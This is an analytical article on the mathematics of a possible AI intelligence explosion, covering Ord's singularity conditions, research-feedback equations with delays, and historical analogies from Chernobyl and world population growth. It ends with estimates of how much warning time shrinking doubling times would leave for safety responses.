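where f(A) is the gain from one trip. Take f(A) = A² and start from A = 2. The smooth version of this rule reaches infinity in half the time of a single trip. The stepwise version gives 6 after one trip, then 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The number of digits roughly doubles each time, but every value is finite, because it is one finite number added to another. No choice of f changes this.

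So A can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many trips fit in before it, which means that the trips must keep getting shorter. Write $T_n$ for the generation time of the nth trip. Ord proves that A has a finite-time singularity exactly when

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}T_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}(A_{n+1}-A_n)=\infty.$$

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many trips finish before any given date, so A is still finite then, however large the gains are. If the gains add up to a finite number, A approaches a ceiling, however many trips there are and however quickly they finish.

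Ord illustrates this with two extreme loops. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by $2^A$. In the second, it takes $1/n^{1.01}$ units and adds only 1/n to A. The first loop has no singularity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while in the second A reaches infinity at time 100.6. Yet the first would be far more alarming to live through. If both start at A = 1, then by time 2.1 the first has completed four trips and its A has 620 digits, while A in the second is about 3. Whether a model has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it grows at any stage people might see.

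### Two years, one year, half a year

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years as long as the community of computer scientists stays the same size, and that progress speeds up in proportion as AI enlarges that community. With steady spending on new machines, the equations reach infinity after about 4½, 11 or 21½ years. The shortest figure applies if a year's budget, at the initial price, buys machines equal to the whole human community, and the longest if it buys a hundredth of that. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but still thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

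Ord simplifies the example to a loop in which AI researchers run on computers and their work doubles the speed of those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings are complete after four years.

Infinitely many development cycles can fit into a finite time even if speed does not double with each one. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models computers that produce the knowledge used to build faster computers. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, which could happen if both the speed and the number of computers rise with knowledge, the model reaches a singularity, where computing power becomes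 infinite in a finite time. The same boundary appears in the lengths of the development cycles. If the first cycle again takes two years and the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the cycles last 24, 12, 8 and 6 months, and their total length grows without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the cycles last 24, 6, 2.7 and 1.5 months, and all of them fit into 3.3 years. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) used smooth equations and found much the same narrow boundary that Ord later described with A ln A and A(ln A)².

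Suppose that no cycle can be shorter than three months, because designing, building and testing new machines always takes at least that long. The outcome then depends on how much the faster researchers achieve in each cycle. The table shows computing speed relative to the start.

| Month | No minimum cycle | Three-month minimum, one doubling per cycle | Three-month minimum, gains rise with research speed |
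|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | infinite | 32 | 64 |
| 51 | – | 64 | 16,384 |
| 54 | – | 128 | more than $10^{620}$ |

The minimum cycle length makes no difference until month 45. By then the researchers are 16 times as fast as at the start and could do the work for another doubling in six weeks. If each cycle delivers only one doubling, their speed then grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year. If each cycle delivers every improvement the researchers have had time to work out, the next cycle brings two doublings, the one after that eight, and the third 2,048.

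The numbers in the last column are unrealistic because they leave out physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but they show why Ord distinguishes generation time from doubling time. In the final cycle, the doubling time is about an hour, while the generation time is still three months. A shrinking doubling time is enough for super-exponential growth, but a singularity also requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. A minimum cycle length therefore always rules out a singularity, but growth returns to exponential only if something also limits the proportional gain per cycle.

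### A three-month delay in the research equation

Li and colleagues put a delay into Jones's research equation, which does include the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Today's labour depends on the software of D months ago, because nothing newer has reached deployment, while the difficulty of the next idea depends on today's software:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c'\,A(t)^{1-\beta}A(t-D)^{\lambda}.$$

Substituting $B=A^{\beta}$ turns this into $dB/dt=K\,B(t-D)^{r}$, where K is a constant. B's growth rate depends only on its value D months ago, so if B was finite throughout the past D months, it grows at a finite rate throughout the next D months. The same reasoning applies to each later period of D months. So as long as D is above zero, A never reaches infinity, whatever the value of r. Li and colleagues show that this also holds when improvements arrive at random times.

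Growth is still very fast when r is above 1. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by r over each delay. With r = 1.386 and a delay of three months, it doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that is 100 times as good as at the start would be 10,000 times as good 6.4 months later, and 100 million times as good 6.4 months after that.

A three-month delay postpones the steep part of the curve by much more than three months. Li and colleagues assume that software starts out improving at a rate of one doubling per 4.5 months and that the workforce has gained nothing from earlier improvements still on their way. Under these assumptions, solving the delayed equation numerically gives software about 5 times as good after one year, 50 times after two and nearly 5,000 times after three. Without the delay, it would be 26 times as good after one year and infinite in month 17, when the delayed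 version has improved only about tenfold. The logarithm of A a little more than doubles during the third year, so the long-run 6.4-month rule does not yet apply. Growth still keeps accelerating, with the doubling time down to about 2.7 months after two years and 1.3 after three.

Delayed neutrons lower a reactor's growth rate, ln k/T, by lengthening T, but the number of neutrons still grows exponentially, by a factor of k each generation. In the delayed research loop, the corresponding long-run rate, ln r/D, is the growth rate of the logarithm of A, so each delay multiplies the number of digits in A by roughly r. The delay slows the research loop from hyperbolic growth to nearly double-exponential growth, which is still much faster than the reactor's exponential growth.

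Burtsev derives the same rate by following the effect of one small extra improvement. He defines a reproduction number, $\mathcal{R}$, as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, the effect of the improvement grows from cycle to cycle. More staff or compute can speed up this growth, but only up to a rate of $\ln\mathcal{R}$ divided by the delay. In Li and colleagues' equation, the strength of the feedback is λ and the rate at which progress gets harder is β, so $\mathcal{R}$ equals r. With a reproduction number of 2 and the half-year delay that Burtsev considers plausible, the effect of a small improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, could double no faster than every six months.

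Progress can still be fast when amplification is limited, as Burtsev's scenarios show. With no feedback, moving from broad human-level competence to superintelligence on his capability scale takes 72 years. With the strongest feedback he considers, it takes 0.45 years, which is less than one half-year delay. By the time AI reaches the first level in that scenario, improvements from the preceding months have already made research fast enough to reach the second without new ones. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to show a range of behaviour and says that no direct estimates of them exist, so the scenario is not a forecast. It is still a good reason not to treat the length of a cycle as the minimum warning time.

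### Could a fast channel get round the delay?

Some improvements take effect within hours and require no training, such as a better scaffold or faster code for running a trained model, so the assumption above that every improvement has to wait does not always hold. Li and colleagues say that their result does not cover a loop with an extra instantaneous channel. Such a channel would resemble the prompt neutrons in a reactor, which appear immediately and can sustain the reaction on their own if k is high enough.

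Their equation shows how strong the channel would have to be. Split the exponent λ into a fast part, $\lambda_f$, that acts at once and a slow part, $\lambda_s$, that acts after the delay:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c'\,A(t)^{1-\beta+\lambda_f}A(t-D)^{\lambda_s}.$$

If $\lambda_f$ is below β, this has the same form as before, with β replaced by $\beta-\lambda_f$, and the proof that A stays finite still works. If $\lambda_f$ is above β, the fast channel alone outpaces the growing difficulty of research, and A becomes infinite however long the slow channel takes, which is the loop's equivalent of prompt criticality. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the fast channel would need about 72% of the total feedback to reach this threshold.

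A weaker fast channel would still speed up growth. If $\lambda_f$ were 0.4, a little over a quarter of the total, and the delay were three months, the logarithm of A would in the long run double every 4.2 months instead of every 6.4.

Ord doubts that fast channels can sustain an explosion, because each improves only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. A fixed model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold might find some improvements, but he thinks it very unlikely to take off towards infinity. Faster code also has a limit, because no program can exceed the chip's peak speed. In the split equation, $\lambda_f$ would therefore fall towards zero as the easy gains ran out. Software would be better by a fixed factor, and the slow loop would again determine the growth rate.

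This argument is plausible, but Ord supports it with reasoning, not measurements. A new model may also allow further improvements to its scaffold, in which case each slow cycle would begin with a quick burst of progress. That would increase the gain per cycle without removing the need to wait for the next model.

In a reactor nearly all the neutrons take the fast channel, so k in Chicago Pile-1 was within 1% of the value for prompt criticality. If Ord is right, most of the feedback in AI research passes through the slow channel, so the loop is much further from that point. Burtsev notes that the strength of the feedback cannot be separated from the growing difficulty of research using existing data, and estimating how much of the feedback passes through each channel would be harder still. The length of the cycle should be easier to measure. Ord suggests that governments could require leading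 AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for initial training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

### From human speed to machine speed

The slow channel can also speed up if developers find ways to train and test models more quickly. If they could keep doing so without end, the generation times might add up to a finite total. Ord considers this highly unlikely because he expects each kind of improvement to need some minimum time, even if AI cuts today's times by a large factor.

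His picture of an intelligence explosion follows from that floor. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, each development cycle gets shorter and the growth rate rises. During this super-exponential phase, a hyperbola might fit the data well, and extending it would give a date for the singularity. But the growth rate rises more slowly as the generation time nears its floor, so the predicted singularity never happens. Capability then grows exponentially again, at machine speed, until it approaches a ceiling and levels off.

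Exponential growth at machine speed depends on each development cycle raising capability by the same proportion, which Ord finds quite plausible but does not derive. If each cycle added the same absolute amount, capability would rise in a straight line. If the proportional gain kept growing, as in the last column of the table, the growth rate would keep rising even after the generation time reached its minimum. How far capability could rise is just as uncertain. Ord lists limits on chips, neural networks, training data and the AI system that starts the process, any of which could stop growth well below the limits of intelligence itself.

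He also warns that the lack of a singularity is not reassuring, because AI could make research dangerously fast without changing the shape of the curve. If AI made progress a constant ten times as fast as people manage alone, each year would bring a decade's progress. At Genewein and colleagues' conservative rate of a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency per year, that would multiply efficiency by about 59,000 each year.

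## Chernobyl and world population as systems whose growth rate rose with size

Growth rates can rise with size in real systems as well as in equations about AI. The Chernobyl reactor's growth rate did so for a few seconds, and the human population's did so for most of the past two thousand years. Fermi's pile kept a fixed k because it ran too cold to alter its own materials, but a power station's reactor boils water, and the steam changes k.

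### How steam raised k

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK, a design in which graphite slows the neutrons and water flows through about 1,660 tubes of fuel to remove heat. Because the graphite slows the neutrons, the water's main effect is to absorb some of them. Steam is much less dense than water and absorbs far fewer. So when the power rises and more water boils, more neutrons survive to split atoms, k goes up, and the power rises further. Engineers call the change in k per percentage point of steam the void coefficient, because steam bubbles are "voids" in the water. In an RBMK it could be positive. In most Western power reactors the water also slows the neutrons, so boiling lowers k and limits the rise in power.

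The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992) estimates that turning all the water to steam would raise k by four to five times the delayed-neutron fraction in a core on its normal refuelling cycle. An increase of one such fraction is enough to take a critical reactor to prompt critical. In normal operation, a rise in power lowered k overall because other effects, mainly that hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons, outweighed the effect of the steam.

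On the night of 26 April 1986 the balance had reversed. The operators were preparing a turbine test when the power collapsed to about 30 megawatts. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* attributes this to an operating error, but the IAEA review doubts that explanation. At low power xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core, and the operators pulled out nearly all the control rods to compensate. They got the power back to 200 megawatts, about 6% of the design figure. Calculations after the accident found that the equivalent of six to eight rods was left in the core, although the rules required a shutdown at 15. Pulling out rods also made the void coefficient larger. The operators did not know that, and probably did not know the rod figure either, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes each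 time.

### Nine seconds

The test began at 01:23:04, when the operators shut off steam to the turbine. Four of the eight cooling pumps began to slow, but the power stayed flat for the next half minute. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later alarms showed the power above 530 megawatts, at least 2.6 times its starting level. At 01:23:49 another alarm indicated that a fuel channel had burst.

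Nobody knows how high the power went, because the instruments were too slow to follow it. Three computer models from Soviet institutes put the peak at 3.5, 9 and about 80 times the starting level, and none of them reproduced the alarms at three seconds. In one set of calculations, varying the assumed initial power distribution by 20% changed the calculated power after six and a half seconds from 31 to 64 times the starting level.

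Pressing the shutdown button probably made things worse. Each control rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing section, and as a fully withdrawn rod came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and raised k there. Engineers had found this flaw at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania three years earlier, but nobody had corrected it. The IAEA review calls the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", but adds that the first cause of the surge is not certain. The most likely explanation is that the rods started the surge and the steam amplified it. Chernobyl is good evidence that a reactor can raise its own k, but it isn't a case of feedback starting by itself.

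### An equation with an end date

A simple model shows what this feedback does to growth. Let P be the power. Suppose the growth rate has a fixed part, a, and a part that rises in proportion to the power, bP. Then

$$\frac{dP}{dt}=(a+bP)P=aP+bP^2.$$

To solve it, put u = 1/P. The equation becomes du/dt = −au − b, so the quantity u + b/a shrinks exponentially, and

$$\frac{1}{P(t)}=\left(\frac{1}{P_0}+\frac{b}{a}\right)e^{-at}-\frac{b}{a}.$$

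The power becomes infinite when the right-hand side reaches zero, which happens at

$$T^*=\frac{1}{a}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{a}{bP_0}\right).$$

Even if the feedback term bP starts at only 1% of a, the power reaches infinity after 6.7 of the original doubling times. Plain exponential growth would have multiplied the power by 101 in that time.

The outcome depends on the signs of a and b. With b at zero, the equation describes Fermi's pile. With b negative, as in a reactor where steam lowers k, the growth rate falls as the power rises, and the power settles at a/|b|. With b positive and a negative, the power falls toward zero if it starts below |a|/b and goes to infinity if it starts above. A reactor running steadily with a positive power coefficient is exactly at that threshold, so any small rise in power leads to further rises unless the controls stop it.

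The equation leaves out a lot. Heat takes time to pass from the fuel into the water. Steam also can't exceed 100% of the coolant, so bP stops growing when the tubes boil dry.

In the real reactor, two things worked against the surge. The first was that uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons as it heats up. The IAEA review lists a drop in k of 0.000012 per degree, which over 2,000 degrees comes to 0.024, roughly what boiling away all the water would add. This is an overestimate, because the effect weakens at high temperature. Fuel elements also begin to break up at around 3,000°C, so the effect reached its full strength only near the point where the reactor destroyed itself. Fragments of hot fuel met water, the burst of steam ruptured more tubes, and the pressure jammed the control rods halfway down. The loss of cooling water raised k yet again. The second thing, which ended the chain reaction,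 was that the core blew apart and the scattered fuel no longer formed a lattice that could sustain it.

So fission can show either kind of growth. The important difference is whether the multiplication factor stays fixed as the system grows or depends on the system's state. Self-improving AI would have the second kind of factor if r is above 1, and Chernobyl's reactor had it as an unintended result of its design.

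### A population that raised its own growth rate

Biologists have long used the same equation with b negative. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly at first, but their growth rate falls to zero as they crowd one another. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot proposed that b might be positive for people. Creatures that can communicate can cooperate to deal with their environment, so a larger population might grow faster per head.

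They gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve with three free numbers:

$$N(t)=\frac{1.79\times10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}}.$$

The typical gap between curve and estimate was 7%. In AI research terms, the feedback exponent ε was 1.01, so the growth rate rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of people. The curve reaches infinity at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026, with a standard error of five and a half years. Each doubling took about half of the time remaining until that date. When Li and colleagues recalled the prediction in October 2026, the date was a month away. By then the formula gave a population of more than a trillion, while the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

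The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in 1993, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. In his model, each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. For most of history, people multiplied until food per head fell back to subsistence, so population rose in step with technology. Together, these make the growth rate of population proportional to population. That is ε = 1, the value given by the 1960 fit, which used no theory of invention.

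Kremer also tested the idea by comparing regions that had been isolated from one another. When the ice sheets melted about 10,000 years ago, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed technology faster, and by 1500 the regions' levels of technology did rank in order of size. Four regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size, but a pattern in total world population could not by itself have produced this ranking.

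### What broke the loop

World population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year. It fell below 1% in 2020 and is now about 0.9%. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline slightly.

| Year | Population by the 1960 formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Yearly growth by the formula | Yearly growth, UN |
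|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 | 42% | 0.9% |

The growth rate dropped below the curve in the mid-1970s, but the population did not until about twenty years later. In between, anyone who compared headcounts would have thought the prediction was doing well. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published the article *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted date. This was because growth in the 1950s and 1960s had been faster than the formula required, and the surplus took decades to disappear.

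The loop broke at the step from more food to more people, not because of famine. Von Foerster and his co-authors had expected food technology to keep up with population for at least three more generations, and so far it has. Once output grew faster than population could, incomes rose, more children survived, more women went to school, contraception became available, and parents chose smaller families. Women had about five children on average in the 1960s and have about 2.2 now. The 1960 paper called for a way of holding families to just over two children, which von Foerster and his co-authors thought would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. For the most part, people had smaller families without being told to, though China and some other governments used coercion.

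The world totals available in 1960 could not have shown that growth would slow. The growth rate was still rising, and the fit looked more secure as the predicted date of infinite population approached. By its authors' estimate, Charlemagne could have predicted that date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. But a curve can fit past data well even if growth has a limit, as long as the limit has hardly begun to act. If a ceiling reduces the growth rate in proportion to how much of it the population has used up, a population at a hundredth of the ceiling grows 1% slower than the hyperbola, far too little to notice in estimates that scatter by 7%. The date also depends on details of the fit. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of the model, shows that a curve with a slightly different exponent and an infinity around 2100 also fits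 reasonably well.

Birth records, which the fitted hyperbola did not use, contained evidence about the weak link in the feedback loop. Fertility in France had been falling since around 1800, and much of western Europe had followed by the 1930s. Demographers had already described a general pattern in which death rates fall first and birth rates later. In 1958 the United Nations used assumptions about births and deaths in each region to project about 6.3 billion people for 2000. The hyperbola gives 7.0 billion, and the actual figure was 6.2 billion. The baby boom was still in progress in 1958, however, so a decline in fertility was not certain.

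### How much evidence a rising rate needs

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses the population forecast as a warning. He argues against the claim that self-improving AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people after a long period of accelerating growth. He accepts that a quantity may accelerate for a while, but disputes the inference that it will keep accelerating as it grows a thousandfold, because many things grow quickly and then level off. He considers sustained hyperbolic growth so unusual that it starts with a low probability and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He does not think it is enough to show that such growth is physically possible, or that some considerations point towards it.

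He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He notes that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that chips kept improving only because companies spent vastly more on research. The estimates of r already allow for this effect through β, so the argument has less force against the present models than it may seem to. It is still a reason to expect r to fall later if the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than it has so far.

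His first argument is stronger because the historical estimates of r measure a mechanism rather than extrapolate a curve. But the estimates are imprecise, and they don't show how long r would stay above 1.

Ord defends the AI equations with the usual reply that a model can fail eventually and still hold over a range large enough to matter. The population record partly supports him. The hyperbola failed completely as a forecast for 2026, but population grew roughly twentyfold, from a few hundred million to 5.7 billion, before it fell below the curve. An exponential would have described those two thousand years less well.

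How far the reply carries depends on where the ceiling is. Add one to the research equation, so that the growth rate falls to zero as software quality A approaches a maximum M:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c'A^{1+\varepsilon}\left(1-\frac{A}{M}\right).$$

The growth rate now rises until A reaches ε/(1+ε) of the ceiling, then falls. With Chan and colleagues' central value of ε = 0.39, the peak comes at 28% of the ceiling. If software can improve a hundredfold in total, growth at its fastest is about 2.7 times as fast as at the start. With room for a thousandfold improvement it is 6.5 times as fast, and with room for a millionfold, 96 times. A low ceiling would make the acceleration hard to distinguish from a few years of unusually fast progress, while a high one would allow nearly everything that people fear or hope for from an intelligence explosion, without anything becoming infinite. This form of ceiling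 is only one of many. For population, where ε was about 1, it would put the fastest growth at half the final level, but the growth rate actually peaked at about a third of the maximum that the United Nations now expects.

Nobody knows M for AI software. Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. They expect frictions to turn the growth into an S-curve, as usually happens in finite systems, but say the point at which this would happen in AI research is unknown.

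These two cases can't settle whether AI self-improvement would follow the same pattern. They were chosen because their growth rates rose, so they don't show how often a feedback loop gets that far, and neither ran on software. They do show that such growth can happen outside mathematics, and that a limit on growth need not be a safe one. Births fell long before the Earth ran out of room, so the limit on population took effect at a level people could live with. The Chernobyl reactor also had limits, but they took full effect only as it broke apart. Knowing that AI progress must level off somewhere is therefore little help in predicting whether it would do so before or after causing harm.

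In both cases, the useful warning came from individual links in the feedback loop, namely the control rods and steam at Chernobyl and the number of children per family in the world population. The corresponding links in AI research are how much labour a better model adds, how much of that labour a company puts back into research, and how much harder the next improvement is to find. The first two depend partly on companies' decisions, as family size depended on parents' decisions.

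## How much time a shrinking doubling time leaves

If the multiplication factor is fixed, an observer who knows exactly how AI research responds to its own output can use the doubling time to calculate how long it will take to reach a given level of capability. Software that doubles in quality every 4.5 months will be eight times as good after three doublings, or 13.5 months, and about a thousand times as good after ten, or 45 months. Every doubling takes the same time, so the observer only has to do the calculation once.

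If the growth rate is rising, the same sum gives too long a time. The error depends on how quickly the doublings get shorter.

### Counting the doublings that are left

Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes $2^{-\varepsilon}$ times as long as the one before. If the next one takes a time d, the time R left before the singularity is

$$R=d\,(1+2^{-\varepsilon}+2^{-2\varepsilon}+\dots)=\frac{d}{1-2^{-\varepsilon}}.$$

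This sum has the same form as the one for the neutron level in a subcritical pile, with $2^{-\varepsilon}$ in place of k. The total is 2.0 times the length of the next doubling for ε = 1, 4.2 times for ε = 0.39 (the value from Chan and colleagues' central estimates) and 14.9 times for ε = 0.1.

The formula doesn't depend on the date or the level of capability, so the ratio of the time remaining to the next doubling time is the same at every stage. With ε = 0.39, 17 months remain if the next doubling takes four months, and about a month remains if it takes one week.

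An observer can time only the doublings that have already happened. The last one took longer than the next one will, so the remaining time is a smaller multiple of the last doubling time than of the next. The difference is exactly one, which gives multiples of 1.0, 3.2 and 13.9. With ε = 1, all the remaining growth takes as long as the doubling that just finished.

The remaining time is also roughly proportional to 1/ε, so an observer who thinks ε is 0.2 when it is 0.4 will expect nearly twice as much time as there is.

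### Finite levels arrive first

Self-improving AI could cause trouble at a finite level of intelligence, before the singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the time to any finite level using the same integral as for the time to the singularity, but with that level as the upper limit. If growth is hyperbolic, growing by a factor $M$ takes a fraction $1-M^{-\varepsilon}$ of the time to the singularity. With ε = 0.39, that is 59% for a tenfold gain, 93% for a thousandfold gain and 99.5% for a millionfold gain.

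The table gives these times as multiples of the next doubling.

| Feedback exponent | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 3.3 | 10.0 | 19.9 | never |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 7.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 |
| 0.39 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The date of the singularity is close to the date of any large gain only when the exponent is high. At ε = 0.1, a thousandfold gain arrives in half the time it takes to reach the singularity, so someone who planned around the singularity would expect twice as much time as they had before that gain.

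The table also shows why a ceiling on software quality may not provide much extra time. With ε = 0.39, a starting pace of one doubling per 4.5 months and a ceiling at 2,000 times the starting level, the ceiling equation from the population discussion gives 16.0 months for a thousandfold gain, compared with 15.5 months without the ceiling. The delay is this short even though software is by then halfway to the ceiling and growing at half the rate that the hyperbola predicts.

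### Feedback that hides behind ordinary growth

The pure hyperbola assumes that all growth comes from the loop. Today much of it comes from human researchers and the chips that companies buy, which would keep AI improving even without feedback. The equation that described the power surge at Chernobyl can represent this mixture. The growth rate is a + bA, where a is the steady part from outside the loop and bA is the part AI adds.

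While bA is small, the growth looks exponential. Let x be bA/a, the proportion by which the growth rate exceeds its original value. The earlier formula for the singularity then becomes simple when time is counted in original doubling times, meaning the doubling time that a alone would give:

$$\text{time left}=\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{x}\right).$$

The table compares this with the forecast of someone who measures the current growth rate correctly but assumes that it will not change.

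| Rise in growth rate so far | Original doubling times to singularity | In months, if the original doubling time is 4.5 | Original doubling times to a thousandfold gain, if the rate stopped rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7 | 30 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 15.6 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The growth rate takes 3.2 original doubling times to go from 1% to 10% above its original value, nearly half the time that was left at 1%. Reaching 50% takes only 1.9 more, and reaching 100% another 0.6. Most of the time available for a response therefore passes while the growth rate looks almost normal. At 10%, an observer who assumes the rate will stay there expects a thousandfold gain after 9.1 original doubling times, but the equation gives 3.4.

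These figures come from an equation that no one has fitted to AI progress. They also assume that AI's part of the growth rate rises in direct proportion to A, as the steam feedback did in the Chernobyl equation. If it rises as $A^{0.39}$ instead, every time to the singularity in the table must be divided by 0.39. A growth rate that is up 10% then leaves 8.9 original doubling times, one that is up 50% leaves 4.1, and one that has doubled leaves 2.6. The time left therefore depends heavily on the exponent, and a single measurement of the growth rate is not enough to determine it.

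### What chance does to the date

Research results arrive irregularly, but the equations so far treat progress as smooth. Li and colleagues instead model it as separate improvements that arrive at random, each multiplying software quality by the same factor. The average wait for the next improvement shortens as quality rises, and ε sets how quickly. Whether the model reaches infinity still depends only on whether r is above 1, but the model now gives a range of dates instead of a single date.

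With ε = 0.39 and improvements that each double software quality, the average time left is 4.2 times the current expected doubling time. The actual time left has a 5% chance of being less than 2.1 times that doubling time and a 5% chance of being more than 7.1 times. If the expected doubling time is 4.5 months, the average is 19 months and the 90% range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

The relative uncertainty in the remaining time stays the same as the end approaches. Every doubling shortens all future waits by the same proportion on average, so the range of possible remaining times is always a scaled copy of the original. After five doublings, the expected doubling time is 1.2 months, and the remaining time averages 4.9 months, with a range of 2.5 to 8.3. The range is narrower in months, but its upper end is still 3.3 times its lower end. Even the best possible forecast has a typical error of 37%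 of the average time left.

In this model, the expected time until the next improvement is the same whether the wait has just begun or has already lasted three months. The forecast date therefore gets later most of the time, by a month for each month without an improvement, and suddenly becomes earlier when the next improvement arrives.

That behaviour comes from an assumption about waiting times that fits unpredictable discoveries better than scheduled work. A company that has started a three-month training run knows roughly when it will finish. When improvements come from such runs, the company's staff could probably forecast them better than the model allows, though outsiders might not.

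The size of the improvements matters as much as their timing. The table gives times to the singularity in months, assuming ε = 0.39 and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months. The last column gives the shortest doubling time at which a twelve-month response can start and still be ready in time with 95% probability.

| Each improvement multiplies quality by | Average | 5% to 95% range | Chance of singularity within a year | Doubling time needed at the start of the response |
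|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | negligible | 3.5 |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% | 5.6 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% | 7.9 |

Li and colleagues give the threshold of 5.6 months for doubling-sized improvements, and the other thresholds follow from their ranges. The smooth equation would give a threshold of 3.2 months. Large, rare improvements make the average date later but also make a very early date more likely, and a response has to be ready before the early dates. With doubling-sized improvements and a doubling time of 4.5 months, the twelve-month response would be ready in time in 86% of cases, which falls short of the 95% standard.

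Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research. Li and colleagues say that the size of an improvement has no direct counterpart in the data. They also prove that, for a given average time to the singularity, the date in their model is most predictable when all improvements are the same size, so a mixture of small and large ones would widen the range.

### An exponent that nobody knows exactly

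All of this assumes that ε is known, but estimates of r allow values on both sides of 1. Li and colleagues fit a log-normal distribution (a bell curve in the logarithm of r) to the 90% interval for one of the three subfields of AI research, 0.73 to 2.09. Under that distribution, there is a 74% chance that r is above 1 and a 26% chance that it is too low for an explosion.

If r is above 1, the median time to the singularity under the smooth equation is 17.3 months, close to the 16.65 months from the central estimates. But there is a 15% chance that the singularity takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten.

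Values of r just above 1 cause this long tail because they make ε tiny and the wait very long. The chance of waiting longer than a time t falls only as 1/t, so the average waiting time is infinite, even though the singularity is certain to arrive eventually whenever r is above 1. An average date is therefore useless for planning under this kind of uncertainty.

The early dates are more useful. On the same distribution, the chance of reaching the singularity within a year is about 25%, almost the same as the chance of never reaching it. There is a 5% chance that r exceeds 2.09, which would bring the singularity within 1.3 of the current doubling times. Even if improvements arrived perfectly smoothly, a twelve-month response would have to start while the doubling time was still at least 9.2 months to have a 95% chance of finishing in time. This is stricter than the 5.6 months needed to allow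 for chance alone, so a better estimate of r could provide several months of warning.

The estimated chance of an explosion depends heavily on the data used. Chan and colleagues report two other intervals, and log-normal distributions fitted to them in the same way give chances of about 51% and 97% that r is above 1. Li and colleagues say their percentages are a check on the calculation under one chosen distribution and do not show that the distribution is right.

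### Setting deadlines in doubling times

Many responses take a fixed amount of calendar time. Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines, but people would still have to manufacture the vaccines, distribute them and administer them one person at a time. Such a response takes up a growing share of the remaining time as the doublings get shorter.

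It therefore makes sense to set the deadline for starting a response as a doubling time. Companies and governments can try to measure whether the doubling time is approaching 5.6 months, but nobody can know when the singularity is twelve months away. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that plans based on their model should follow the current expected doubling time rather than the calendar.

The threshold scales with the length of the response. For doubling-sized improvements, ε = 0.39 and 95% confidence, a three-month response must start while the expected doubling time is at least 1.4 months, and a three-year response while it is at least 17 months. Current estimates of the software doubling time range from about 4.5 to 9 months. By this rule, if companies fully automated AI research today, it would already be too late to start building a safeguard that takes three years. Work on such a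 safeguard would have to begin well before full automation.

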